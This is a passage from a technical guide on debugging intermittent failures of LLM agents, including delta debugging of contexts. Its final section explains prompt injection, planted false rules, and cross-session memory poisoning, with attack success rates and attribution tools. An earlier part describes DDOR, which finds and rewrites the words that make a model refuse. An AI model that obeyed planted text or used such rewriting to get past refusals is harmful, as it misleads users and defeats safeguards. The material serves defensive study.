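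Some of the harm comes from what the model itself wrote earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took recorded conversations, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. In a test on 264 conversations, the average score rose by 6.9 points out of 100. Because the replacement also shortened the context, they ran the test again with "Acknowledged" repeated until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The score still rose by 6.8 points, so the gain came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context. Removing the replies did not always help, though. In the full set of 2,973 conversations, it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 14.9 points.

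Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. In 48.4% of those with a pass-or-fail task, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success. But they tried about six replacements per conversation and compared each with the original outcome instead of a fresh rerun, so some of these conversations would have succeeded on a rerun without any replacement. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements at temperature 0, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

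### Long contexts, summaries and wrong documents

Long contexts make some tasks harder. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 11 models' scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Recent models have improved most on the simpler tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. *LEAPS* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that performance still fell in longer contexts when a model had to track something that changed or learn a pattern.

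Cutting the context doesn't always help. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 to 5.8 points higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. A summary can also drop a detail that a later step needs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two fixed methods of compressing an agent's history. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent scored lower with compression in five of six comparisons. One method cut the share of software tasks solved from 13.3% to 6.2%, although the agent attempted each task only once.

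Long runs contain more steps and more text, and either could explain why they fail more often. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave models the same sequence of operations with either a full or a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline. However, the study used old models such as GPT-4o-mini, and shortening the history also removed some of the agent's earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

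The position of a fact can matter too. Research that Mittal cited found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long input. But when Li and colleagues replaced single replies, the effect hardly depended on how far the reply was from the end of the conversation, so the latest text isn't necessarily the most important.

A short text can also cause failures if it is wrong, such as an outdated page or a note from another customer's ticket. The agent may still fail even if the right document is also in the context. Handa and Azad found that even in conversations where the system had found every passage it needed, the models scored 11.6 points lower if the question had arrived in pieces.

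The refund agent's context reaches only about 18,000 tokens at step 9, and one page adds about 2,000. So length is probably not the cause, but it is easy to test.

### Faults in the tools

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce AgentChaosBench, a set of traces with known faults. They ran five multi-agent systems on five inputs each, once normally and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 traces. They then asked language models to name the fault from the trace alone. The table shows how often the strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, included the right fault in its first three guesses.

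| Fault | What the researchers did | Recognised (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Made a tool return an error | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | Let a request to another agent time out | 23 |
| Slow tool | Delayed a result by about 15 seconds | 11 |
| Wrong agent | Sent a task to a different agent | 10 |
| Slow agent | Delayed another agent's answer by about 15 seconds | 7 |
| Corrupted result | Altered the content of a tool's answer | 4 |
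| Wrong tool | Sent a call to a different tool | 3 |
| Loop | Made the agent repeat the same call | 2 |
| Bypassed check | Let through a request that a safety check should block | 1 |
| Oversized result | Put far too much text into the context | 0 |

The model's first guess was right 24.8% of the time, and it named both the fault and its location in 22% of cases. Random guessing would name the fault correctly about 9% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, almost half of the model's first guesses changed. Giving the readers a normal trace of the same input helped with faults that can be found by comparing sizes or times. For one smaller model, recognition of oversized results rose by 55 percentage points. The normal trace didn't help with corrupted results or bypassed checks, which look normal unless the reader knows the right answer.

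An investigator who suspects a tool fault should cause it on purpose. She can cut off an order record after the first item, serve last month's version of a page, or delay a payment record until after the agent looks for it. If the agent fails more often than in otherwise identical runs without the fault, the fault can cause the failure. She also needs to know how often the fault occurs in real runs, since a rare fault can't explain many failures.

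### The test of the policy page

The engineer picks 50 of the 80 recorded runs in which the agent opened the outdated page. She picks them at random whether or not they failed, because a set made up only of failures would tend to look better on any second attempt. Then she does the following:

1. She restores each run up to the point at step 3 where the page arrives.
2. She prepares three versions of what the agent receives: the outdated page, a short message saying that the page is unavailable, and a neutral page. The neutral page is the shop's guide to packing parcels, which she trims to the same number of tokens and gives the same layout.
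3. She lets the agent continue live from step 4, twice for each run and version, with the simulated payment tool.
4. She puts all 300 continuations in random order.
5. She has the checker grade the results without telling it which version produced them.

The search results from step 2 quote the current rule and stay in the context throughout, so the agent can pay the right amount without the page. The engineer restarts at step 4 because the agent's recorded reasoning at that step may already repeat the page's content.

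| Version | Failures in 100 runs | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | 44 | 35% to 54% |
| No page | 4 | 2% to 10% |
| Neutral page of equal length | 5 | 2% to 11% |

The outdated page raises the failure rate by 39 points compared with a neutral page of the same length, so its content is the trigger. Removing the page without testing a neutral one would not have ruled out that any extra page distracts the agent. The failure rates with the neutral page and with no page differ by one point, with a typical error of about three, so length could add at most about seven points.

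The effect is also large enough to explain the whole rise between the two weeks, as expected from the counts. A model update could still have contributed, and the test doesn't show which words on the page mislead the agent or who put them there.

### Two weaker versions of the same test

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent had read, they kept the earlier steps, removed the document from the context and ran the rest again. Across 23,322 such cases, the median deletion did not change the answer, the quality of the next search or the number of steps.

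Some documents mattered indirectly. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party, then used her name in its next search. Someone reading through the documents for suspicious ones might skip such a passage because it doesn't state the governor's party.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that about a third of the documents looked useless on their own but were important to the agent. That figure is probably too high. They didn't rerun the agent with its context unchanged, so they can't tell how much the results would have varied anyway, and answers were slightly better on average after a deletion. They also didn't replace the deleted documents with neutral ones, and they tested only one small model.

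ContextEvo, the system that Li and colleagues built to improve how agents manage their context, uses a comparison that needs less computation. It restores a run up to one decision, edits the context, and samples that decision up to five times with each version of the context. This takes at most ten model calls, but it measures only the agent's next action, not whether the task succeeds. The refund engineer could use it to see how often the agent writes down the outdated rule at step 5.

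But five draws are too few for most intermittent failures. If the agent writes down the wrong rule 44% of the time with the page and 4% of the time without it, five draws per condition would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in ten.

### Factors that act together

Changing one thing at a time can miss two factors that raise the failure rate only in combination. Suppose an agent fails in 4% of normal runs, 4% of runs with only a truncated tool result, 4% of runs with only an old note in its memory, and 60% of runs with both. An engineer who adds either factor alone to normal runs will find no effect on the failure rate.

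A factorial design tests every combination. With two factors there are four, and the interaction between them is

60 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 56 percentage points

The interaction would be zero if each factor had the same effect with or without the other. The design also needs fewer runs than testing each factor separately, because every run provides data on both. With 50 runs per combination, the engineer can compare 100 runs with each factor against 100 without it. The typical error of the interaction is twice that of a single factor's average effect, so measuring the interaction equally well takes four times as many runs.

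Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, used this kind of design to ask whether the model or the program around it is to blame for failures. They combined four models with four agent programs, ran each task four times, and analysed 52,168 runs in all, including some extra comparisons. Here are the average scores out of 100 for two of the models and two of the programs:

| Model and benchmark | OpenCode | Codex CLI |
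|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, software repair | 62.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, software repair | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3, planning with long contexts | 21.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, planning with long contexts | 31.0 | 50.7 |

MiniMax M3's low score on software repair in Codex CLI came from the combination of model and program. MiniMax M3 had the best score of the four models when it ran in OpenCode, and Codex CLI was the best of the four programs for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the planning tasks, the same combination of MiniMax M3 and Codex CLI did best of all. So an investigator who fixes a failure by replacing the model can't conclude that the program was sound.

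The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, so six factors produce 64. An engineer can run a carefully selected fraction of them and still estimate each factor's average effect, but she can't tell some interactions apart.

### Testing many suspects

Testing many factors raises the risk of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 factors, each needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. Holm's method controls the same risk but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

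The outdated page's effect would easily pass either test. If the page caused failures no more often than the neutral page, a gap as large as 44 failures to 5 would occur in fewer than one in a billion experiments.

The 4% of runs that fail without the page remain unexplained. These failures may come from sampling noise, several rare triggers, or both. By the earlier formula, detecting even a factor that causes half of them would take about 1,570 runs per version. Running both versions would take nearly eight weeks of the shop's tickets. A factorial design would at least let the engineer test several suspected factors with the same runs.

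## Reducing the context to the part that produces the failure

The outdated policy page makes the refund agent fail, but the page is about 2,000 tokens long and the engineer doesn't know which words mislead the agent. She could delete paragraphs by hand until the failures stop, but delta debugging does this systematically. It removes parts of a failing input, tests what remains, and keeps the smallest part it finds that still produces the failure. The method assumes that a test gives the same result every time, so it has to be adapted for an agent that fails only some of the time.

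### How delta debugging works

Andreas Zeller used a graphical program that relied on GDB, a tool for examining other programs as they run. A new release of GDB changed 178,000 lines of its code, and the graphical program no longer worked with it. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes an algorithm that finds the responsible change. It applies half of the changes to the old version and runs a test. If the test fails, it searches that half; otherwise, it tries the other half. If the seventh of eight changes caused the failure, the algorithm finds it in five tests.

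Sometimes both halves work on their own, so the failure needs a change from each. The algorithm then searches each half in turn while keeping all of the other half applied. If changes 3 and 6 cause a failure only together, the search takes seven tests. Zeller's program traced the GDB failure to a single change within a few hours.

This version suits an investigator who has one context that worked and another that fails. Someone who has only a failing input can use ddmin, the later algorithm that Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) set out in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*:

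1. Split the input into two parts.
2. Test each part on its own. If one still produces the failure, discard everything else and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test the remainder, called the complement. If a complement still produces the failure, keep it and repeat from step 2 with its remaining parts.
4. If no part and no complement produces the failure, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat from step 2.
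5. Stop when every part is a single element and the failure disappears whichever one you remove.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A much smaller failing input may still exist. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-line program that sets c to 3, later computes c again, and crashes when it uses c. After 30 tests, ddmin has removed only the line that sets c to 3. That line and the last one are enough to cause the crash, but ddmin never tests those two lines on their own.

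According to Zeller, reducing an input of n elements takes log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst. For 16 elements, that is between 4 and 304 tests.

The 1999 algorithm is guaranteed to find a minimal set of changes that causes the failure if three assumptions hold. Adding changes to a failing set must never make the failure go away (monotony). A single set of changes must be responsible for the failure (unambiguity). Every combination must give a clear result (consistency). An agent can violate all three, and it also violates the unstated assumption that one run is enough to decide each test.

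### Reducing a page when the agent fails 44% of the time

The engineer returns to the failed run in which she resampled every step. With the outdated page in the context, the agent writes down the wrong rule at step 5 44% of the time. The recorded step 4 repeats nothing from the page, so she can restart at step 5. She divides the page into 16 blocks of about 125 tokens and replaces each block she removes with neutral text of the same length. The title and date stay in place. Suppose one block is harmful, and the run fails 4% of the time without it.

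Getting from 16 blocks to one takes four halvings. With one run per test, the harmful half has to fail all four times for the search to go straight to the answer, and the chance of that is

0.44⁴ ≈ 0.04

If the agent happens to succeed on the half that contains the harmful block, ddmin goes on to test smaller parts, but the search takes longer and may leave harmless blocks in the result. A chance failure on the harmless half is worse, because ddmin keeps that half and no later test will contain the harmful block.

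Suppose instead that she runs each test 20 times and keeps a half only if it fails at least 5 times. The half with the harmful block should fail about 9 times, and a harmless half about once. The harmful half then reaches 5 failures 97.7% of the time, so she has about a 91% chance (0.977⁴) of recognising it at all four halvings. She would wrongly keep a harmless half about once in 1,000 tests.

Here is how the search goes:

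| Blocks left on the page | Failures in 20 runs | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1 | Tests the other half |
| 9 to 16 | 9 | Keeps these eight |
| 9 to 12 | 8 | Keeps these four |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | Tests the other half |
| 11 and 12 | 10 | Keeps these two |
| 11 | 8 | Stops |

Block 11 contains the old refund rule. The search took six tests of 20 runs each, or 120 runs. This is also the average if the harmful block is equally likely to be in any position. Testing both halves at every step would take 160 runs, and removing each of the 16 blocks in turn would take 320.

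She can reduce the number of runs further by ending each test as soon as its result is certain. She keeps the half after five failures and drops it after 16 successes. Her decisions stay the same, but the average search takes only about 80 runs.

A full continuation from step 5 takes five decisions, so 120 continuations take 600. But this run never recovered once the agent had written down the wrong rule, so the engineer can sample only the decision at step 5 and check which rule the agent wrote. That takes 120 decisions and doesn't require the simulated payment tool. However, she would miss a block that misleads the agent only later, for instance when it issues the refund at step 7.

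In the worst case, the search would take 304 tests of 20 runs each, or 6,080 runs, as many as the shop's agent does in 15 weeks. This could happen if the failure depended on a combination of many blocks.

### Probabilistic delta debugging solves a different problem

*Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProbDD, a popular variant whose probabilities describe how likely each element is to be necessary. Despite its name, it does not deal with random failures, and the test must still give a yes-or-no result.

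ProbDD gives every element i a starting probability pᵢ of being necessary. It then chooses a set of elements to remove that makes the expected gain as large as possible:

expected gain = (number of elements removed) × Π(1 − pᵢ)

The product covers the elements in the set. It is the chance that none of them is necessary. Suppose each of the 16 blocks starts at 10%. Removing nine gives an expected gain of 9 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.5 blocks, and no other number does better. If the failure persists, ProbDD deletes all nine for good. If it disappears, at least one of the nine was necessary, so ProbDD raises the probability of each to

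0.1 / (1 − 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.16

and chooses again.

ProbDD uses the results of earlier tests to avoid many of ddmin's hopeless attempts. In the worst case, the number of tests grows in proportion to n, compared with n² for ddmin. When Wang and colleagues replaced ddmin with ProbDD in two existing tools, the tools took 63% and 45% less time. Zhang and colleagues later showed that the probabilities are little more than counts of how often removing an element has failed, and that plain counters work just as well. They also point out that ProbDD doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result.

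With one run per test, ProbDD would do badly on the refund page. If it removed nine blocks including block 11, the agent would still fail 4% of the time, and one such failure would make ProbDD permanently rule out block 11. The engineer could use ProbDD to choose what to remove if each test consisted of 20 runs. She can do more runs per test when the search needs fewer tests.

### Why the search favours lucky results

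Even with many runs per test, reduction tends to end with an input that fails less often than intended. Groce and Holmes noticed this in software tests that failed so often that nobody had realised they were flaky. After delta debugging, some failed only once in 10 to 20 runs.

They compare the problem to publication bias in science. If journals publish only positive results, some of those results will be flukes. A reduction algorithm tries hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps those that seem to preserve the failure, and some will seem to do so only by luck. The algorithm normally can't go back, so it bases all later reductions on these lucky results.

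Suppose a heading on the refund page makes the old rule more convincing, and removing it lowers the failure rate from 44% to 15%. In 20 runs without the heading, the agent would still have about a 17% chance of failing at least 5 times. If the search tests five candidates with this lower failure rate, there is a 61% chance that at least one meets the 5-failure threshold.

The remedy that Groce and Holmes propose is to repeat every positive result. To check whether a candidate fails at a rate of at least p:

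1. Run it N times and count the failures.
2. If the share of failures is below p, reject it immediately.
3. Otherwise, do another N runs, and accept the candidate only after M batches in a row have reached p.

Bad candidates usually drop out after the first batch, so most of the runs go to the promising ones.

They tried this on an artificial test with 500 operations, each of which had a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of behaving unpredictably, so the full test was almost certain to behave unpredictably. Ordinary delta debugging reduced it to two operations, with about a 20% chance of unpredictable behavior. When they required the reduced test to behave unpredictably in at least 50 of 100 runs, the true probability was still well below 50%. When they used ten batches of ten runs instead, the probability was close to 60%, and the search needed far fewer runs.

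The same pattern appeared in a real test of redis-py, a widely used database library. The original test had 287 steps and behaved unpredictably about half the time.

| Rule for accepting a reduction | Steps left | Probability of unpredictable behaviour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delta debugging | 16 | 24% | 38 seconds |
| At least half of 100 runs | Not stated | Below 24% | Over 2,000 seconds |
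| At least half in each of 10 batches of 10 | 14 | Higher than with ordinary delta debugging | Just over 10 minutes |

The improvement comes partly from repetition and partly because passing ten batches of ten is much harder than passing one batch of 100. A candidate with a true probability of exactly 50% would pass the single batch 54% of the time, but all ten small batches less than 1% of the time. Raising the threshold for the single batch might have achieved about the same accuracy, but without the saving from early rejection.

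With three batches of 20, the refund engineer would accept a page with a 15% failure rate in only about one of 200 tests. She would also reject more good candidates, which lowers the chance of recognising the harmful half at all four halvings from 91% to 75%. The average search would take about 280 runs, which cost as much as 56 full continuations because she samples only step 5.

Whatever rule she uses, the counts from the search are a poor estimate of the final failure rate, because she kept the candidates that scored high. So she runs 200 new full continuations from step 5. The agent fails in 42 of the 100 with only block 11 left on the page, and in 5 of the 100 with only block 11 removed. Block 11 is enough to produce the failure, and no other block on the page causes it nearly as often.

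### When a reduced input fails more often

Reduction can also make a failure more reliable. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied software that controls machines. In one system, a partly random algorithm decides which elevator answers each call. The other is a simulated robot that follows a track, with small differences in timing and physics between runs. A test of the elevators covers a full day with thousands of passengers, so the researchers wanted to find the shortest stretch that still leads to the failure. They compared three algorithms:

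- **Stochastic delta debugging** runs each candidate 30 times. It groups the original failures by similarity and picks the most common group. One statistical test checks that the candidate produces that failure about as often as the original or more often, and another checks that the failures look alike.
- **The optimised version** runs a candidate once and moves on if the expected failure appears. It does the 30 runs only if the failure is missing, or at the end to verify the result. If a candidate turns out to be bad, it goes back to an earlier one.
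- **The environment-aware version** first looks for moments when the system was at rest, such as when all the elevators had stopped, and tries to start from one of those.

The researchers ran each algorithm ten times on six elevator scenarios and three robot tracks, for a total of 270 runs. The optimised version had a lower median time than the basic one in all nine cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The optimised version also produced significantly shorter inputs in five cases. Using moments of rest made the inputs significantly shorter in one case, and in another it made the search about 43 minutes slower.

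In every case, the reduced input reproduced the failure more often than the original did. The optimised version's median reproduction rate was 100% on two robot tracks and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run has many points where random variation can divert the system before it reaches the failure, and that shortening the run removes most of them.

That explanation is convincing for their systems, but it doesn't contradict Groce and Holmes. The elevator and robot searches mainly cut away the beginning, so the system starts close to the failure. Replaying an agent from a late step does the same, and failures recurred more often in SymTrace's replays than in full reruns. In the artificial test of 500 operations, every operation added its own chance of unpredictable behaviour, so removing operations had to lower the total chance. Removing blocks from a page could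 make the failure more or less likely.

The optimised version's shortcut would help less with the refund agent because, even with the harmful block present, the first run fails only 44% of the time. More than half of the good candidates would still need the 30 runs. The check that failures look alike can also accept a candidate too easily, because it only requires that no significant difference is found, and a difference is hard to detect when the candidate has produced only a few failures.

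### Finding the words that make a model refuse

Researchers have started to use delta debugging on language models. *DDOR* looks for the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. In one example, a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which only asks how to stop a program. The search reduces the question to "kill". Another model then replaces that word with "terminate", and the original model answers.

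In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each request into sentences, and into words once only one sentence is left. They test only complements, which are versions of the request with one piece removed. A small model judges whether each answer is a refusal, and it agreed with human reviewers on 394 of 400 answers. A search takes about 14 calls to the tested model on average. Across six models, rewriting only the words the search found stopped 52% of the refusals on one set of harmless requests and 86% on another.

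The search needs few calls because it runs each test only once, at temperature 0. That is reasonable if a model refuses a given text nearly always or nearly never, but borderline refusals may still vary from call to call. At the refund agent's failure rate, a search with one call per test would rarely find the right block.

The researchers warn that a request may contain several independent triggers, but the search returns only one. This may partly explain why so many refusals remained after the rewriting. They also note that a shorter text may trigger a refusal through a different mechanism. One request asks for a misleading email "for a security awareness training exercise", and the search reduces it to "create misleading", removing the words that show the request is harmless. The model may have a better reason to refuse the fragment than to refuse the full request.

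Delta debugging can also be used to look for the part of a prompt that makes a model succeed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to minimise the worked examples in a prompt.

### Cutting a run from 129 steps to 8

The same idea applies to the steps of a run. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves an agent's instructions and tools by studying its failures. Before diagnosing a failed run, the system looks for the few steps that are enough to reproduce the failure.

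To test this, the researchers used about 300 software-repair tasks, each with one successful and one failed run of the same agent. They counted every message as a step, so a model's action and the tool's result were two steps. A language model read the failed run and proposed which steps to keep. The researchers then reran the commands and file edits from those steps, in order, in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results came from the live environment rather than the recording.

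In this study, the researchers repeat the kept actions, and then the agent continues on its own until it stops. The model therefore makes new decisions only after the repeated part. When VERSE itself uses replay, it stops after the recorded commands and never calls the model. This tests whether the commands lead to the failure, but not whether the agent would choose them again.

A reduced run counts only if it fails exactly the same tests as the original. One run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. The first two proposed reductions, with 8 and 12 steps, reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures, so neither counted. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14.

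Of 298 failed runs, 78.9% had a reduced version that passed this check. The median length fell from 129 steps to 8 for failed runs and from 127 to 4 for successful runs. Because a model rather than ddmin proposes the steps, some of the remaining steps may be unnecessary.

The researchers also asked the model to correct the step it thought was at fault. One edit turned 50.3% of the failures into successes, and up to five edits turned 67.1%. A repair counted only if it worked in two replays. But the agent had already solved each of these tasks at least once, and the researchers report no paired placebo. If the agent succeeded half the time from the chosen step without any correction, a quarter of the runs would pass both replays. The 50.3% probably overstates how much the edits helped.

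In software repair, a reduced run may also fail the same tests as the original run for a different reason. The tests that describe the bug fail until someone fixes it, so a run with most of its work removed may fail them because the repair is unfinished. Of the 235 reduced runs, 5 failed without any edit by the agent. The other 230 kept at least one of its edits, which makes unfinished work a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

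Two harmful steps can be much worse than one. When Wang and colleagues inserted a single fault into successful runs, 35.7% of the runs failed. In a separate experiment with pairs of faults, 81.0% failed. The kind of fault mattered even more. Duplicating a loop of retries made 99.2% of runs fail, while cutting text from the context made only 0.4% fail, which suggests that these agents could do without much of what they had read.

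### Where reduction goes wrong

Deleting text shortens the context and shifts whatever follows the deletion, and either change could affect the agent. Replacing the text with neutral text of the same length avoids both changes, but the new text may have effects of its own.

Some deletions produce a context that the model's provider won't accept. For example, removing the result of the policy search but leaving the request for it may cause the provider to return an error. That error is neither a success nor a failure of the agent, and counting it as either will skew the reduction. Zeller met the same problem with program changes that don't work without each other. He called such tests "unresolved", and his extended algorithm splits the changes more finely until it gets a clear result. He also recommends grouping related changes. In one of his examples, three of eight changes depended on each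 other, and knowing this in advance would have reduced the number of tests from 16 to 5. The refund engineer can treat each tool request and its result as one block.

If two blocks can each trigger the failure, the search may find only one of them. Suppose the old refund rule appeared in block 4 as well as block 11. The search would find that blocks 1 to 8 produce the failure, discard the rest and finish at block 4. If the shop then corrected block 4, the agent would still fail because of block 11, and someone might conclude that the search had found the wrong block. Zeller advises undoing the change that the algorithm finds and running the algorithm again. The engineer can also test the second half of the page after the first half has produced the failure, which takes 20 extra runs at the first halving.

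If a failure needs two blocks that lie in different halves, neither half will reproduce it. With an ordinary program, two passing halves show that the failure needs a combination of blocks. With the refund agent, both halves can also pass when a single block is harmful, because the half containing it passes by luck about 2% of the time. The engineer should repeat both tests before starting the longer search for a combination.

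The agent may also fail on the reduced context for a new reason. Comparing the details of this failure with those of the original catches some of these cases. For the refund agent, the checker should check whether the agent wrote down the rule from the old page, because a different wrong rule would point to a different cause.

But the details of a failure can match even when its cause has changed. In the runs that succeed, the agent notices the date on the page. If the engineer had let the search remove the date, the agent could not have seen that the rule was old and might have copied it almost every time. The search would have accepted the deletion because the same mistake became more frequent, but the shortened page would no longer reproduce the original problem, which is that the agent overlooks a date that is there. When the failure rate jumps after a deletion, the engineer therefore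 has reason to put the text back and find out what it was preventing.

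## Deciding whether the trigger was planted by an attacker

The refund engineer knows that an old refund rule on one policy page misleads the agent, but not whether somebody put it there to cheat the shop. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker can also plant a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a fake refund rule. *AttnTrace* (2025) calls this knowledge corruption.

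### Why an attack looks like an intermittent failure

An agent sees planted text only in runs where it opens the page, email or file containing it, and even then it follows the text only some of the time. Whoever controls a web page can also show the text to some visitors and hide it from others. If a page showed the planted text on half of all visits, and the agent failed on 84% of those visits and 4% of the rest, it would fail in 44% of the runs where it opened the page, as in the refund case.

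Recent models rarely follow planted text on a single attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen. In fifteen attempts, the attacker's chance was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the other companies' models.

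These rates depend on which attacks the testers try. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% in fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. The later card reports 4.8% for the same model on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Anthropic also reports tests that used attacks developed against earlier Claude models. The safeguards in the last column include classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

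| Fable 5.1's task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The successful attacks were concentrated in certain scenarios, much as the refund failures were in certain tickets. If every browsing attempt had the same 2.64% chance of success, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only ten did, and in those ten the attacks worked in 29 of 100 attempts. So an agent can be safe from a planted text in most situations and still follow it about 30% of the time in a few.

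The coding test was harsher than most real attacks would be, because Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Attack success rates have also fallen quickly for some tasks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop without safeguards, and that at least one of 200 attempts worked 78.6% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in OpenAI's tests, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content.

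Whether an attack succeeds can depend on which model answers. When a classifier flags a request as possibly related to hacking, Anthropic's service may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the answered requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and no attack succeeded. The classifier didn't divide the requests at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and on Gray Swan's benchmark attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate whichever model answered. Still, an engineer who reruns a failed task and sees it succeed should check the model name in the response, because a different model may have answered.

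### Why the failure rate can't reveal intent

An honest page and a planted one with the same text would both mislead the agent 44% of the time, so more replays would not make either explanation more likely. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds of planting after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) / P(evidence if honest)

Replaying identical text doesn't change the odds, because the last fraction is 1. Evidence about the page's history can change them. Suppose 2% of the pages that mislead agents are planted, giving odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that an unknown account edited the page the night before the failures began, and that such an edit is 50 times as likely for a planted page as for an honest one. The odds then rise to 50 to 49, a probability of about 51%.

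The trigger's wording can also be misleading. Willison describes an OpenAI report in which some models in training wrote injection-like text into their own summaries, which agents make when they run short of context space. An investigator who found such text could easily blame an outsider for something the agent wrote itself.

### Tools that find the responsible text

Removal tests and delta debugging can find a harmful passage but may take hundreds of runs. Researchers have built faster tools for use after an attack.

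*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an injected prompt as instructions plus the data they refer to. The method splits the contaminated material into segments that each make sense as a unit, then finds the segments that contain injected instructions, and then those that contain injected data. Jia and colleagues report accurate results against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method, but a new attacker may do better than the ones they tested. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, attack success against Fable 5.1 in coding rose from 9% to 57% on the same 40 scenarios. PromptLocate would also be a poor fit for the refund page, because block 11 states a rule and gives the agent no instruction that conflicts with its task.

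*AttnTrace* starts from the harmful output instead. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, to find the passages that influenced the output. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It found that in every vulnerable model, planted text received more attention when an attack succeeded than when it failed. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also separated injected examples from clean ones, scoring 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers transferred a classifier to another model, the score fell to between 0.74 and 0.85.

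The refund shop can't see the attention weights of a hosted model. It could give the same context to an open model, but that would only show which text influenced the open model. The engineer can still use the result to choose which passage to remove first.

*TracLLM* (2025) looks for the texts that led a model to a wrong answer. The researchers inserted malicious texts themselves, so they knew which ones the method should find. The same method can also find the texts behind a correct answer, so the fact that a passage led to an output is not evidence that the passage is hostile. On the refund page, a perfect tool of this kind would identify block 11 no matter who wrote it.

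### Text planted in an earlier session

Some agents save notes for later tasks, and an attacker can use one session to influence another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes memory with two operations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Before session t, the retrieval step ρ uses the task xₜ to choose which memories cₜ to give the agent. After the session, the update U combines the old memory Mₜ₋₁ with the session's record τₜ to make the new memory Mₜ. The attacker inserts text once, into something the agent reads in an earlier session, and can't alter later requests or tool results. An investigator who examines only the later session's web pages would therefore find nothing wrong with them.

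*Hidden in Memory* demonstrated an attack in which outside content makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. The memory can affect later answers, after the original content is gone. The attack planted false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and telling the models to be careful did not consistently help.

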